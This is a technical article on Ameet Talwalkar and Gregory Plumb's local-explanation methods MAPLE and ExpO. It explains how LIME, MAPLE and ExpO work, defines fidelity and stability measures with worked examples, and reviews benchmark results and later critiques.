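# MAPLE and ExpO: Ameet Talwalkar's early methods for local explanations of machine-learning models

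## What is a local explanation, and how is its accuracy measured?

A local explanation is a simple function that approximates a complicated machine-learning model near one input. The model is typically a black box, meaning that people can give it inputs and observe its predictions but cannot follow its workings. It is usually a neural network with thousands of weights. The simple function is typically linear, a weighted sum of the input's features, so a reader can see which features push this one prediction up or down, and by how much. This is useful because a model can predict accurately on test data and still have learned a bad rule. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, recall a model of death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because those patients had received the quickest treatment. A doctor who saw in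 an explanation that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have had a chance to catch the mistake.

Ameet Talwalkar, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on two early methods for local explanations with Gregory Plumb, the first author of both papers. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to training points that a random forest picks out as similar. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduced ExpO, which adds a penalty during training so that a neural network becomes easier to approximate. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the papers in 2018 and 2020. Both methods address the problem that a local explanation can describe its model badly, and that readers can't detect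 this from the explanation's coefficients.

Explanations of a model's predictions can be example-based, global or local. An example-based explanation consists of training cases that resemble the input or strongly influenced the prediction, such as five houses that a pricing model treats much like the one being priced. A global explanation describes the model over its whole range of inputs, perhaps with a small decision tree that imitates it. A local explanation describes the model only near one input, so the explanations for two different houses can give different effects for an extra room and both be correct. MAPLE was designed to combine elements of all three types.

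Some models, such as a short list of if-then rules, are interpretable by design and need no separate explanation, but using only such models may reduce accuracy. The alternative is to train whatever model predicts best and then apply an explainer, a procedure that takes the finished model and an input and returns a local explanation. In the ExpO paper, Plumb and colleagues point out that if these "post-hoc" explanations turn out to be poor, the user usually has no recourse. ExpO is their attempt at a compromise between the two approaches.

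### How LIME builds an explanation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the explainer that serves as the reference point for both MAPLE and ExpO. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME only needs to be able to query the model. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME returns a short list of symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

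1. LIME makes many altered copies of the input. For a text it deletes random subsets of the words; for an image it greys out patches of similar pixels.
2. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the output. With a classifier, this is normally the probability of the class in question.
3. It gives each copy $z$ a weight according to its closeness to the original input $x$. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
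4. It fits a linear model to the recorded outputs, with the weights from step 3 and a cap of $K$ features. It first selects the features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares.
5. The user reads the coefficients.

LIME balances accuracy against simplicity. It looks for the linear function with the smallest weighted squared difference from the model's output, among those short enough for a person to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

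The coefficients of a linear explanation are simple to read. In an example from the ExpO paper, which uses a public dataset of house prices, LIME gives the number of rooms a coefficient of 0.2. Plumb and colleagues had rescaled every feature and the price to have a standard deviation of one, so this coefficient means that increasing the number of rooms by one standard deviation would raise the predicted price by an estimated 0.2 standard deviations.

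For tabular data, however, LIME's public software departs from the recipe above by drawing its samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever the input lies. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) points out that only the weights then make the result local. The researchers trained a random forest on two interleaved crescents of points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three different places. The three fitted boundaries had similar slopes, close to the overall shape of the data, even though the forest's actual boundary ran in different directions near the three points.

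By default, the software also divides each numerical feature into four ranges. A coefficient then measures the effect of a condition such as "feature 3 lies between 1.5 and 7.8" rather than the effect of a unit increase. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that these explanations barely change while the input stays inside its ranges but can change completely once it crosses an edge. They also found that a coefficient can cancel out to zero at certain weighting widths. For a linear model, however, the coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. But their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), had cautioned against reading much into the exact values.

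### Point fidelity, neighbourhood fidelity and stability

A good way to check an explanation is to test it on a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read, each using at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. With a real black-box model, one can only compare the explanation's outputs with the model's, which is how the standard measures work.

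Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input under explanation and $g$ the linear function that the explainer returns for $x$. Point fidelity is the squared gap between explanation and model at $x$ itself:

$$\mathrm{PF}(f,g,x) = (g(x) - f(x))^2$$

Neighbourhood fidelity needs one more ingredient, the neighbourhood $N_x$, which is a probability distribution over inputs near $x$. Let $x'$ be a random draw from $N_x$ and let $\mathbb{E}$ denote the average over such draws. Then

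$$\mathrm{NF}(f,g,N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[(g(x') - f(x'))^2\right]$$

Lower values are better for both measures, despite the name "fidelity". An explainer's score on a whole dataset is the measure's average over many inputs.

The MAPLE paper calls its version of neighbourhood fidelity the causal local explanation metric. "Causal" here refers to how the model responds when someone changes its input, not to causes in the world. For example, an explanation in which asthma lowers the pneumonia model's predicted risk would score very well, because adding asthma to a patient's record does lower the model's output, even though asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

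In the MAPLE paper, Plumb and colleagues object to point fidelity by giving a trivial explanation, a constant equal to the model's own prediction. Suppose that $f(x) = 10x$ and the input is $x = 1$, so the model predicts 10. The constant explanation $g = 10$ has a point fidelity of 0, the best possible score. At $x' = 1.1$, however, the model's output is 11 and the explanation still gives 10, so it is off by 1. If the neighbourhood is a normal distribution around 1 with standard deviation 0.1, the average squared gap is $10^2 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. The correct explanation, $g(x') = 10x'$, scores 0 on both measures. Worse, the constant gives the only feature a coefficient of zero, so a reader would conclude that the feature has no effect. Plumb and colleagues therefore judge explanations over a neighbourhood. The ExpO paper also lists point fidelity for completeness, since earlier work had used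 it.

Neighbourhood fidelity gets worse the more a model's behaviour differs from the best linear description of it. It does not measure how steep or jumpy the model is. The function $10x$, for example, is steep, but a line explains it perfectly.

Stability, the remaining measure, concerns the explainer's behaviour from one input to the next. Write $e(x,f)$ for the explanation that explainer $e$ returns for model $f$ at $x$, treated as a list of coefficients. Then

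$$S(f,e,N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\left[\lVert e(x,f) - e(x',f) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared differences between the two lists. Lower is again better. The thought is that if two nearly identical loan applicants get very different explanations, neither has much reason to trust theirs. On its own, however, stability is easy to satisfy. The constant explanation has a slope of zero at every input, so if one compares slopes it is perfectly stable, and it is still useless. One has to read stability together with fidelity.

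*ABLE* (2025) still names stability and fidelity as the two critical properties of a local explanation. It defines stability slightly more broadly, adding that the explanation should stay about the same when the random seed changes. This is a concern for LIME because it uses random sampling.

### What the choice of neighbourhood does to the score

Everything above depends on the choice of $N_x$. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, with a normal neighbourhood of standard deviation $\sigma$, the best linear fit has an average squared gap of $2\sigma^4$. Widening the neighbourhood from $\sigma = 0.1$ to $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore raises the error from 0.0002 to 0.125, a factor of 625. Real models can be less sensitive to the width. When Plumb and colleagues varied it on the housing data, LIME's neighbourhood fidelity got only slightly worse as the neighbourhood grew. For their main results they used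 normal distributions with $\sigma = 0.1$ on rescaled features.

Using the model's gradient at $x$, which gives the tangent line, avoids the choice, but the tangent can't be adjusted for scale. If the model has small wiggles, the tangents at two neighbouring points can differ greatly, and both may be poor approximations of the model a short distance away.

The shape and position of the neighbourhood matter too. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020), Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, including Plumb and Talwalkar, warn that the usual normal distribution varies each feature independently, although real features are correlated. It can therefore produce inputs unlike anything in the data, where the model may behave erratically, and explanations then score better for fitting that behaviour. Their alternative, mirrored neighbourhood fidelity, swaps the point where the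 explanation is made with the point where it is tested. It draws a realistic input $x$ from the data, takes the explanations made for points near $x$, and measures how well they predict the model's output at $x$.

Laugel and colleagues also argue that the input itself may be the wrong place to centre the samples, because the most interesting point for a classifier is often the nearest one where the decision flips. They sampled around that point and scored explanations by their agreement with the model in a small ball around the original input. On a credit dataset, average agreement rose from 0.67 for default LIME to 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

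A recent test complicates the case against point fidelity. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) used LIME and MAPLE to explain small neural networks on ten inputs from each of 16 datasets. LIME failed to match the model's output at the explained input in all 160 cases, and MAPLE failed in 84% of them. These counts alone are weak evidence against the methods, because a least-squares fit rarely passes exactly through any given point. The size of the gaps is more worrying. On a scale from −1 to 1, LIME's average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across the datasets.

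Some of this follows from averaging. In the $x^2$ example with $\sigma = 0.5$, the line with the best neighbourhood fidelity gives 1.25 at $x = 1$, where the model gives 1. The tangent line matches the model exactly at that point, but its average squared gap is 0.1875, compared with 0.125 for the best line. Koriche and colleagues found the same trade-off in their data. The more LIME's explanation differed from the model at the input, the larger its advantage in average fidelity over the best explanation that had to match the model there.

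They argue that the exchange is a bad one, based on results for a measure called relevance error. It considers the inputs to which the explanation assigns the same value as $x$, and measures how far the model's outputs for them differ from its output for $x$. LIME did worse than their exact method on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The comparison partly favoured their method, which matches the model at $x$ by construction and was designed to minimise relevance error. They also converted all features to yes-or-no form and had the classifiers output only labels, whereas LIME normally works with probabilities. Still, an explanation that misstates the prediction it accompanies is hard to defend. The constant example shows that agreement at $x$ is not enough, but it may still be worth having.

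The ExpO paper's tables show the same pattern. For normally trained networks on seven regression datasets, LIME's point and neighbourhood fidelity were within about 10% of each other, so most of its error was already present at the input itself. On a dataset about crime in US communities, for instance, the two scores were 0.100 and 0.110. MAPLE's scores on that dataset were 0.16 and 0.31, so its error was nearly twice as large over the neighbourhood as at the input.

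The MAPLE tables report root mean squared error, while the ExpO tables report mean squared error, so their figures can't be compared directly. The same error would appear as 0.2 in the MAPLE tables and 0.04 in the ExpO tables, which a reader could mistake for a fivefold improvement. Squaring the MAPLE figures makes them only roughly comparable, because they are averages over repeated runs, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares whenever the runs differ. Both measures are still in use. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), which replaces LIME's linear function with a non-linear one, reports local fidelity as root mean squared error.

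## How does MAPLE explain a prediction, and how well does it do so?

LIME requires someone to decide in advance what counts as close to the input. MAPLE learns this from data. It treats two inputs as similar if the trees of its random forest tend to group them together. When predicting house prices, for example, it can treat two houses as similar even if they differ a lot in a feature that hardly affects the price.

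Both components came from earlier papers that Talwalkar co-wrote. *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2016) introduced SILO, a prediction method that supplies MAPLE's weights. *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees* (Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues, 2017) presented DStump, which ranks the features by importance. Plumb and colleagues combined the two and used them to explain predictions.

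### From a forest to a linear model

A decision tree sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions about single features ("more than six rooms?") until each input lands in a leaf. It predicts the average label of the training points in that leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, which differ because each is trained with some randomness.

Trees favour questions that separate high labels from low ones, so points that share a leaf tend to have similar labels. SILO turns this into a measure of similarity. Let $L_k(x)$ be the set of training points in the leaf that the input $x$ reaches in tree $k$, and let $|L_k(x)|$ be their number. Each of the $K$ trees has a weight of $1/K$ to give out and splits it equally among those points, so training point $x_i$ ends up with a total of

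$$w_i(x) = \sum_{k\,:\,x_i \in L_k(x)} \frac{1}{K\,|L_k(x)|}$$

The weights add up to one and form the local training distribution, which also serves as an example-based explanation because it shows which training cases the result rests on. Bloniarz and colleagues wanted such weights because methods that rely on ordinary distance can perform poorly when there are many features. They proved that, under certain conditions, SILO is consistent, which means that its predictions converge on the true function as the data grow. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explainers, generalizes from MAPLE to treat locality as a modelling assumption about which inputs may stand in for nearby ones, rather than a purely geometric choice.

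DStump scores each feature using only the split at the root of each tree. The score $s_j$ of feature $j$ is the sum of $r_k$ over the trees whose root splits on $j$, where $r_k$ is how much the root split of tree $k$ reduces the impurity of the labels (for numerical labels, usually their variance). MAPLE keeps the $d$ features with the highest scores and uses the same ones for every input.

This takes little computation, but it can miss features that matter in combination. Suppose the output is high when exactly one of two features is high. A split on either feature alone may not separate high outputs from low ones, so both features can score close to zero even though together they determine the output. The guarantee that Plumb and colleagues cite for DStump assumes that the features' effects add up, so it doesn't cover this case.

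Finally, MAPLE fits a weighted linear regression. Let $z_i$ contain a constant 1 and the $d$ chosen features of training point $i$, and let $y_i$ be its label. The coefficients for input $x$ are

$$\hat\beta_x = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,(y_i - \beta^T z_i)^2$$

The prediction is $\hat\beta_x^T z$, where $z$ contains the constant and the same features of $x$. MAPLE chooses $d$ by trying every value from 1 to the total number of features and keeping the one that gives the most accurate predictions on held-out validation data.

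In a small example with one feature, the training points $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ have labels 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the test input is 2.5. The forest has two trees. The test input falls in a leaf with the points 2 and 3 in the first tree, and with 1, 2 and 3 in the second. The point at 2 gets half of the weight in the first tree and a third in the second, so its average weight is 5/12. The point at 3 also gets 5/12, the point at 1 gets 1/6, and the point at 4 gets 0.

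The forest predicts the weighted average of the labels, 3.67. MAPLE's line has a slope of 1.6 and predicts 4.07. The line predicts a higher value because the weighted points centre on 2.25, just below the input, and the line adjusts for that gap. An ordinary regression on all four points would have a slope of 2.6 and predict 5, because the point at 4 would pull it upwards.

### Predictor or explainer

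MAPLE can replace a black-box model or explain one. When it replaces one, it fits the forest and the regression to the true labels. The same linear model then makes and explains each prediction, so the explanation matches the prediction exactly at that input. It can still differ from MAPLE's predictions at nearby inputs, because the weights on the training points change with the input and MAPLE fits a new linear model.

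To explain a black-box model, MAPLE replaces each label $y_i$ with the model's output $f(x_i)$ and otherwise proceeds in the same way. Unlike LIME, it doesn't create altered inputs, which avoids running the model on strange ones. However, MAPLE therefore needs a reasonable set of data, and it has little information to base an explanation on where the data are sparse.

### Jumps, steep changes and stored explanations

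Local linear explanations have trouble with jumps and very steep changes, which Plumb and colleagues call global patterns. For example, a model might output 0 when its single feature is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. If the input is 0.45 and the forest splits exactly at the jump, MAPLE gives weight only to points below 0.5, where the output is constant. The feature's coefficient is then zero, and a reader would conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

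An explainer that samples on both sides of the jump makes a different mistake. If it samples from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, the best line has a slope of about 3.5, which suggests a strong but gradual effect. The line also predicts 0.31 at the input, where the model predicts 0. Its neighbourhood fidelity is 0.09, against 0.31 for MAPLE's flat line. Lower is better, so MAPLE does worse on the measure its creators prefer. Far from the jump, both explanations would be nearly perfect.

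A zero coefficient from MAPLE can therefore mean either that the feature has no effect or that it has a large effect that begins just outside the neighbourhood. Plumb and colleagues propose using the local training distribution to distinguish these cases. One way is to draw a boxplot, a chart of the median and spread, of the feature's values among the heavily weighted training points. If the values lie mostly to one side of the input, there may be a jump on the other side. A more thorough check is to move the input step by step across the feature's range and draw a boxplot at each step.

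They tried this on three synthetic datasets, each with 200 points, five features and some noise. Only one feature affected the output. They trained a random forest on each dataset, used MAPLE to explain the forest, and plotted the 20 most influential training points as the active feature moved from 0 to 1.

- For a linear function, the boxplots were about equally wide, mostly centred on the input, and moved smoothly with it.
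- For a function with two flat stretches and a steep rise between them, they were wide on the flat parts and narrow on the rise.
- For a step function, they stayed put while the input crossed a flat stretch and then shifted abruptly at the jump. They were often off-centre.

For features with no effect, the influential points looked like the whole dataset. The boxplots for the linear function were also off-centre near the ends of the range, where there are no points on the far side. So a lopsided boxplot is a reason to look further but doesn't prove there is a jump. The step-by-step version is more convincing, but someone has to draw and read a series of plots for each feature. Plumb and colleagues give no numerical threshold.

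The local training distribution can also be used to judge whether any of a small set of stored explanations fits a new case. MAPLE can check how probable the case is under the distribution behind each explanation. If it is improbable under all of them, none should be used. In the example with four points, the explanation for 2.5 rightly gives no weight to the point at 4, where the line gives 6.5 but the label is 10. This check is sensible, but the paper contains no experiment on it.

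### The 2018 tests

Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE on eight datasets from the public UCI repository, with all variables rescaled to a standard deviation of one. The table gives root mean squared errors, so lower is better. The black-box model in the last two columns is a support vector regression, which produces a smooth curved function with its standard settings.

| Dataset | Features (kept by MAPLE) | Prediction: linear model | Prediction: forest | Prediction: MAPLE | Explaining the black box: LIME | Explaining the black box: MAPLE |
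|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 (6.4) | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.381 | 0.282 | 0.150 |
| Communities | 103 (54.1) | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.688 | 0.338 | 0.323 |
| Crimes | 103 (20.3) | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.331 | 0.183 | 0.232 |
| Day | 15 (2.5) | 0 | 0.204 | <0.001 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Happiness | 8 (7.7) | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Housing | 12 (10.0) | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.419 | 0.366 | 0.206 |
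| Music | 70 (5.6) | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.326 | 0.304 |
| Winequality-red | 12 (7.1) | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.295 | 0.204 |

MAPLE predicted as well as the forest or better on every dataset except Music. Its largest gains, on Crimes, Day and Happiness, are weak evidence for MAPLE in particular, because a plain linear model did as well or better on all three. A forest predicts in flat steps, so it approximates a line poorly. The gains on Housing and Communities are smaller but more informative, because MAPLE beat both the forest and the linear model there.

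MAPLE can also take its weights from boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The pattern was similar, but MAPLE did worse by a much larger margin on Music, where its error was 0.849, compared with 0.658 for the boosted trees alone.

The fidelity tests used a normal neighbourhood with standard deviation 0.1. In explaining MAPLE's own predictions, MAPLE's lines had lower error than LIME's on all eight datasets, for example 0.07 against 0.238 on Housing. This test favoured MAPLE, because its line matches its prediction exactly at the input. In a fairer test, explaining a support vector model, MAPLE had lower error on seven datasets, and LIME's advantage on the eighth, Crimes, was not statistically significant.

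The result depends on the width of the neighbourhood. At a standard deviation of 0.25, MAPLE still did clearly better than LIME on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red, but clearly worse on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features. Plumb and colleagues argue that 0.25 is unreasonably wide for a local explanation in high dimensions, because random changes to many features add up to a large distance from the original point.

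This defence isn't very strong, because the distance between two typical data points also grows at the same rate with the number of features. With rescaled features, a neighbourhood of 0.25 reaches about 18% of that distance whether there are eight features or 103. Even at 0.1, MAPLE's lead on Communities and Music was slight. Its advantage over LIME in these tests is mainly on datasets with few features.

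### What the reviewers objected to

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Plumb and colleagues raised several objections that still stand. One reviewer, who recommended a marginal accept, pointed out that the largest dataset had only 2,214 rows and asked how MAPLE would perform on more complex black-box models trained on more data. The support vector model was a poor substitute for such models. Its prediction error on Crimes was 0.895, compared with 0.327 for the linear model.

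The same reviewer asked for a fidelity comparison with SILO alone, to see what DStump contributes. The paper makes this comparison only for accuracy, where DStump helps most on datasets with many features. On Crimes, for example, it cuts the error from 0.531 to 0.331. The authors replied that SILO's explanations would use many more features and so be more complex, and the reviewer accepted the point. The argument holds for Music, where MAPLE keeps about six of 70 features. It is weaker for Housing, where MAPLE keeps 10 of 12, and Happiness, where it keeps nearly all 8. On Communities, MAPLE's own explanations are also complex, with 54 coefficients.

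The reviewer also noted that the paper shows MAPLE detecting global patterns only in simulated data, and said that solving a new regression for every input seemed inefficient.

### XAI-Bench and the decision-tree result

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) later ran independent tests using XAI-Bench, a set of synthetic datasets for comparing explainers, which they released in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*. Because researchers know the distribution that generates the data, they can compute exactly what a model would output on average if one feature were unknown. With real data, they can only estimate this average.

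Three of the benchmark's measures are relevant here. Infidelity, the closest of them to neighbourhood fidelity, adds random noise to the input and compares the change in the model's output with the change the explanation implies. Lower scores are better. Faithfulness treats each feature in turn as unknown, records how much the output changes, and correlates these changes with the explanation's weights. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. The third measure correlates the weights with the true Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over all combinations of the others. SHAP, a popular explainer, estimates these values.

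On a neural network trained on smooth non-linear data, MAPLE had the best infidelity score, 0.019, compared with 0.053 for LIME and 0.050 for SHAP. This fits the 2018 results but is limited evidence for MAPLE, because the explainer L2X came second with 0.025 even though its faithfulness was 0.000, no better than random weights. MAPLE's faithfulness was 0.478, slightly below LIME's 0.524 and well below SHAP's 0.651.

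MAPLE did far worse on a decision tree. Liu and colleagues simulated wine-rating data that kept the correlations between the real wines' features. On this data, MAPLE's faithfulness was 0.034, against 0.368 for LIME and 0.534 for SHAP. On simulated forest-fire data, it was 0.080, against 0.449 for LIME.

The MAPLE paper's account of jumps suggests an explanation. A decision tree consists only of flat regions and jumps. MAPLE's forest will tend to find the same jumps and give most weight to points in the same flat region as the input. The model's outputs at those points are nearly identical, so the coefficients will be close to zero and mostly noise. But faithfulness depends on changes large enough to cross the jumps. One of the benchmark's comparisons supports this explanation. On the same step-like data, MAPLE was significantly less faithful to a decision tree than to a neural network or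 a linear regression, while LIME and SHAP scored about the same on all three models.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, however. On the wine data, MAPLE's weights had a correlation of 0.685 with the true Shapley values, not far below LIME's 0.745, and on the forest-fire data MAPLE was slightly ahead, with 0.804 against 0.779. Coefficients that were mostly noise would not correlate so well. Liu and colleagues don't report the local training distributions, which would be the obvious place to look for an explanation. Their benchmark scores only the weights, so MAPLE's results don't reflect any warning that a boxplot might have provided.

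### Later tests

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explainers on models whose correct explanations are known. Each model is a sum of functions of one or a few features, and the value of each function is the true contribution of its features. They measured error as the cosine distance between the true and explained contributions, which is 0 when the two are proportional.

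Across seven combinations of model and real dataset, MAPLE's error ranged from 0.270 to 0.962 and was higher than LIME's in six. SHAP's error was 0.049 on a set of handwritten digits and at most 0.003 elsewhere. In a neural network for Boston house prices, MAPLE missed the effect of a variable based on the proportion of Black residents, which someone auditing the model for discrimination would want to find. LIME recovered only the average size of the effect. Carmichael and Scheirer also found that MAPLE's feature selection left it with relatively few features.

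The test is somewhat unfair to linear explanations, though, because it takes a feature's contribution to be its coefficient times its value. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, the tangent line is $2x - 1$, so the explained contribution is 2, while the true one is 1. The line describes the model's local behaviour correctly, but the test leaves out the constant term, $-1$, which accounts for the difference. SHAP aims to estimate contributions, whereas LIME and MAPLE estimate the effects of small changes. Missing a feature altogether is still an error, however.

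Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas with up to 1,024 features. All the explainers got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. MAPLE managed to explain 80% of the formulas, compared with 39% for LIME and 91% for SHAP. However, it exceeded a two-week time limit, while SHAP took about 18 hours. The reviewer's concern about efficiency applies mainly to large problems. With up to 64 features, MAPLE was faster than SHAP, and in XAI-Bench it explained 100 inputs in 3.2 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for LIME.

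Recent comparisons often leave MAPLE out. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, a version of SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) still uses XAI-Bench's datasets, including the step-like one, but its baselines are LIME, SHAP and random weights.

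Koriche and colleagues included MAPLE in their 2026 test, after porting its code to a current version of Python because nobody had updated the official repository since its release. MAPLE's average error over the neighbourhood was higher than LIME's on ten of the 16 datasets and lower on the six with the most features. This is the reverse of the 2018 result for wide neighbourhoods, but the comparison was uneven because LIME could use only five coefficients, while MAPLE had no limit and used an average of 598 on the largest dataset. The number varied so much between inputs that a user could not have predicted the length of an explanation.

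On a dataset of medical charges, MAPLE explained each prediction tested with a constant equal to the neural network's output at that input. MAPLE's error over the neighbourhood was 0.013, compared with 0.001 for every other method. Plumb and colleagues had used this kind of trivial explanation in 2018 to show why point fidelity is not enough.

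## How does ExpO train a model to be easier to explain, and at what cost?

LIME and MAPLE explain a model without changing it. ExpO, short for Explanation-based Optimization, adds a training penalty that pushes a neural network to be nearly linear around each training point. The user then runs LIME or MAPLE on the finished network as usual.

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be an ordinary prediction loss, such as squared error. Plumb and colleagues choose the model $f$ that minimizes

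$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal{L}(f,x_i,y_i)+\gamma\,\mathcal{R}(f,N^{\mathrm{reg}}_{x_i})\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the regularizer, $N^{\mathrm{reg}}_{x_i}$ is the neighbourhood it uses during training, and $\gamma$ is the penalty's weight. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives normal training.

### The fidelity penalty

The obvious penalty would be the neighbourhood fidelity of the explainer that the user will eventually run. But running LIME at every training step would be slow, and an explainer may not be differentiable, in which case training gets no gradient from it. ExpO-Fidelity therefore uses a simple stand-in. For each training point $x$, it does the following:

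1. It samples $m$ neighbours of $x$.
2. It runs the network on them and records the outputs.
3. It fits a linear function to those outputs by least squares.
4. It takes the average squared gap between the fit and the outputs as the penalty.
5. It computes how the penalty changes with the network's weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty and the prediction loss together.

The last step works because least squares has an exact formula. Put the neighbours in the rows of a matrix $X$, with a column of ones for the constant term, and the network's outputs in a vector $\hat{y}$. The fitted values are $H\hat{y}$ with $H = X(X^TX)^{-1}X^T$, so the penalty is

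$$\frac{1}{m}\lVert \hat{y} - H\hat{y}\rVert_2^2$$

$H$ depends only on the sampled points. The penalty is therefore a smooth function of the outputs, and through them of the network's weights.

Suppose $x = 0$ and the neighbours are −1, 0 and 1. If the network's outputs there are 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3. It misses by 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so the penalty is 0.22. The gradient pushes the two outer outputs down and the middle one up, which flattens the curve. If the outputs are instead 0, 5 and 10, the function is much steeper, but the penalty is 0 because a line fits them exactly. The penalty, like neighbourhood fidelity itself, depends on the function's curvature and not on its steepness.

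Plumb and colleagues drew the training neighbours from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, five times the width they used for evaluation, because this gave slightly better explanations on the housing data. With rescaled features, these neighbours are about 35% as far from the point as another data point typically is. The width is also twice the width that the MAPLE paper had rejected as too wide in high dimensions. ExpO therefore encourages the network to be linear over fairly large regions, which probably suits LIME because its default samples are widely spread.

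### The one-dimensional and stability penalties

ExpO-1D-Fidelity is a variant that takes less computation. At each step it picks one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalizes the error left after fitting a line to the model's predictions. This misses interactions between features. For example, $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so its one-dimensional penalty is zero everywhere, while its full penalty is about 0.06 with many samples and a standard deviation of 0.5.

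ExpO-Stability drops the linear fit altogether and penalizes any change in the output:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(x'_j)-f(x)\right)^2$$

In the example above, the stability penalty is 0.67 for the outputs 1, 0 and 1, and 16.7 for 0, 5 and 10. The name "stability" is a little misleading, because a steep straight line gets a large penalty even though its slope is the same everywhere and its explanations are therefore perfectly stable. Plumb and colleagues intended ExpO-Stability for images, where a change in a single pixel means little to a person and fidelity is a poor measure.

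### Results on the regression datasets

The main experiments used seven regression datasets and small neural networks with one to five hidden layers. Plumb and colleagues trained each network 20 times with and without a penalty, and evaluated the explanations on test data. They chose the penalty's weight based on prediction accuracy on validation data, so the results show roughly how much fidelity ExpO gains without giving up accuracy, and a heavier penalty could gain more fidelity.

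The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better. "Full" is ExpO-Fidelity, and "1D" is its one-dimensional variant. MSD is a large dataset for predicting a song's release year, and MAPLE was too slow to run on it.

| Dataset | Prediction: none | Full | 1D | LIME's neighbourhood fidelity: none | Full | 1D | MAPLE's neighbourhood fidelity: none | Full | 1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
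| Autompgs | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.0015 | 0.0084 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Day | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.0058 | 0.0012 | 0.00004 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0000003 | 0.00094 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.080 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
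| Winequality-red | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.0330 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0130 | 0.0028 | 0.0017 |
| MSD | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.548 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.0575 | – | – | – |

The full penalty improved neighbourhood fidelity on every dataset, by 59% for LIME on Housing and 92% on red wine. MAPLE's scores also improved, which is stronger evidence for the method because the penalty doesn't use MAPLE's learned neighbourhoods. LIME's stability improved on all seven datasets. Although the penalty applies only at training points, the gains carried over to unseen data. In a 2019 workshop version of the paper, Plumb and colleagues had derived a bound on how much worse fidelity can be on new points. The bound depends on how much the model varies within neighbourhoods.

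The abstract's claim of "at least a 25% improvement" in fidelity is slightly too strong. In five of the 26 comparisons for the full penalty, error fell by only 18% to 23%. (The comparisons cover LIME on seven datasets and MAPLE on six, each at the input and over the neighbourhood.) All five are on Communities and Music, which have 102 and 69 features but fewer than 2,000 rows each. MSD has 90 features and half a million rows, and LIME's error there fell by 75%.

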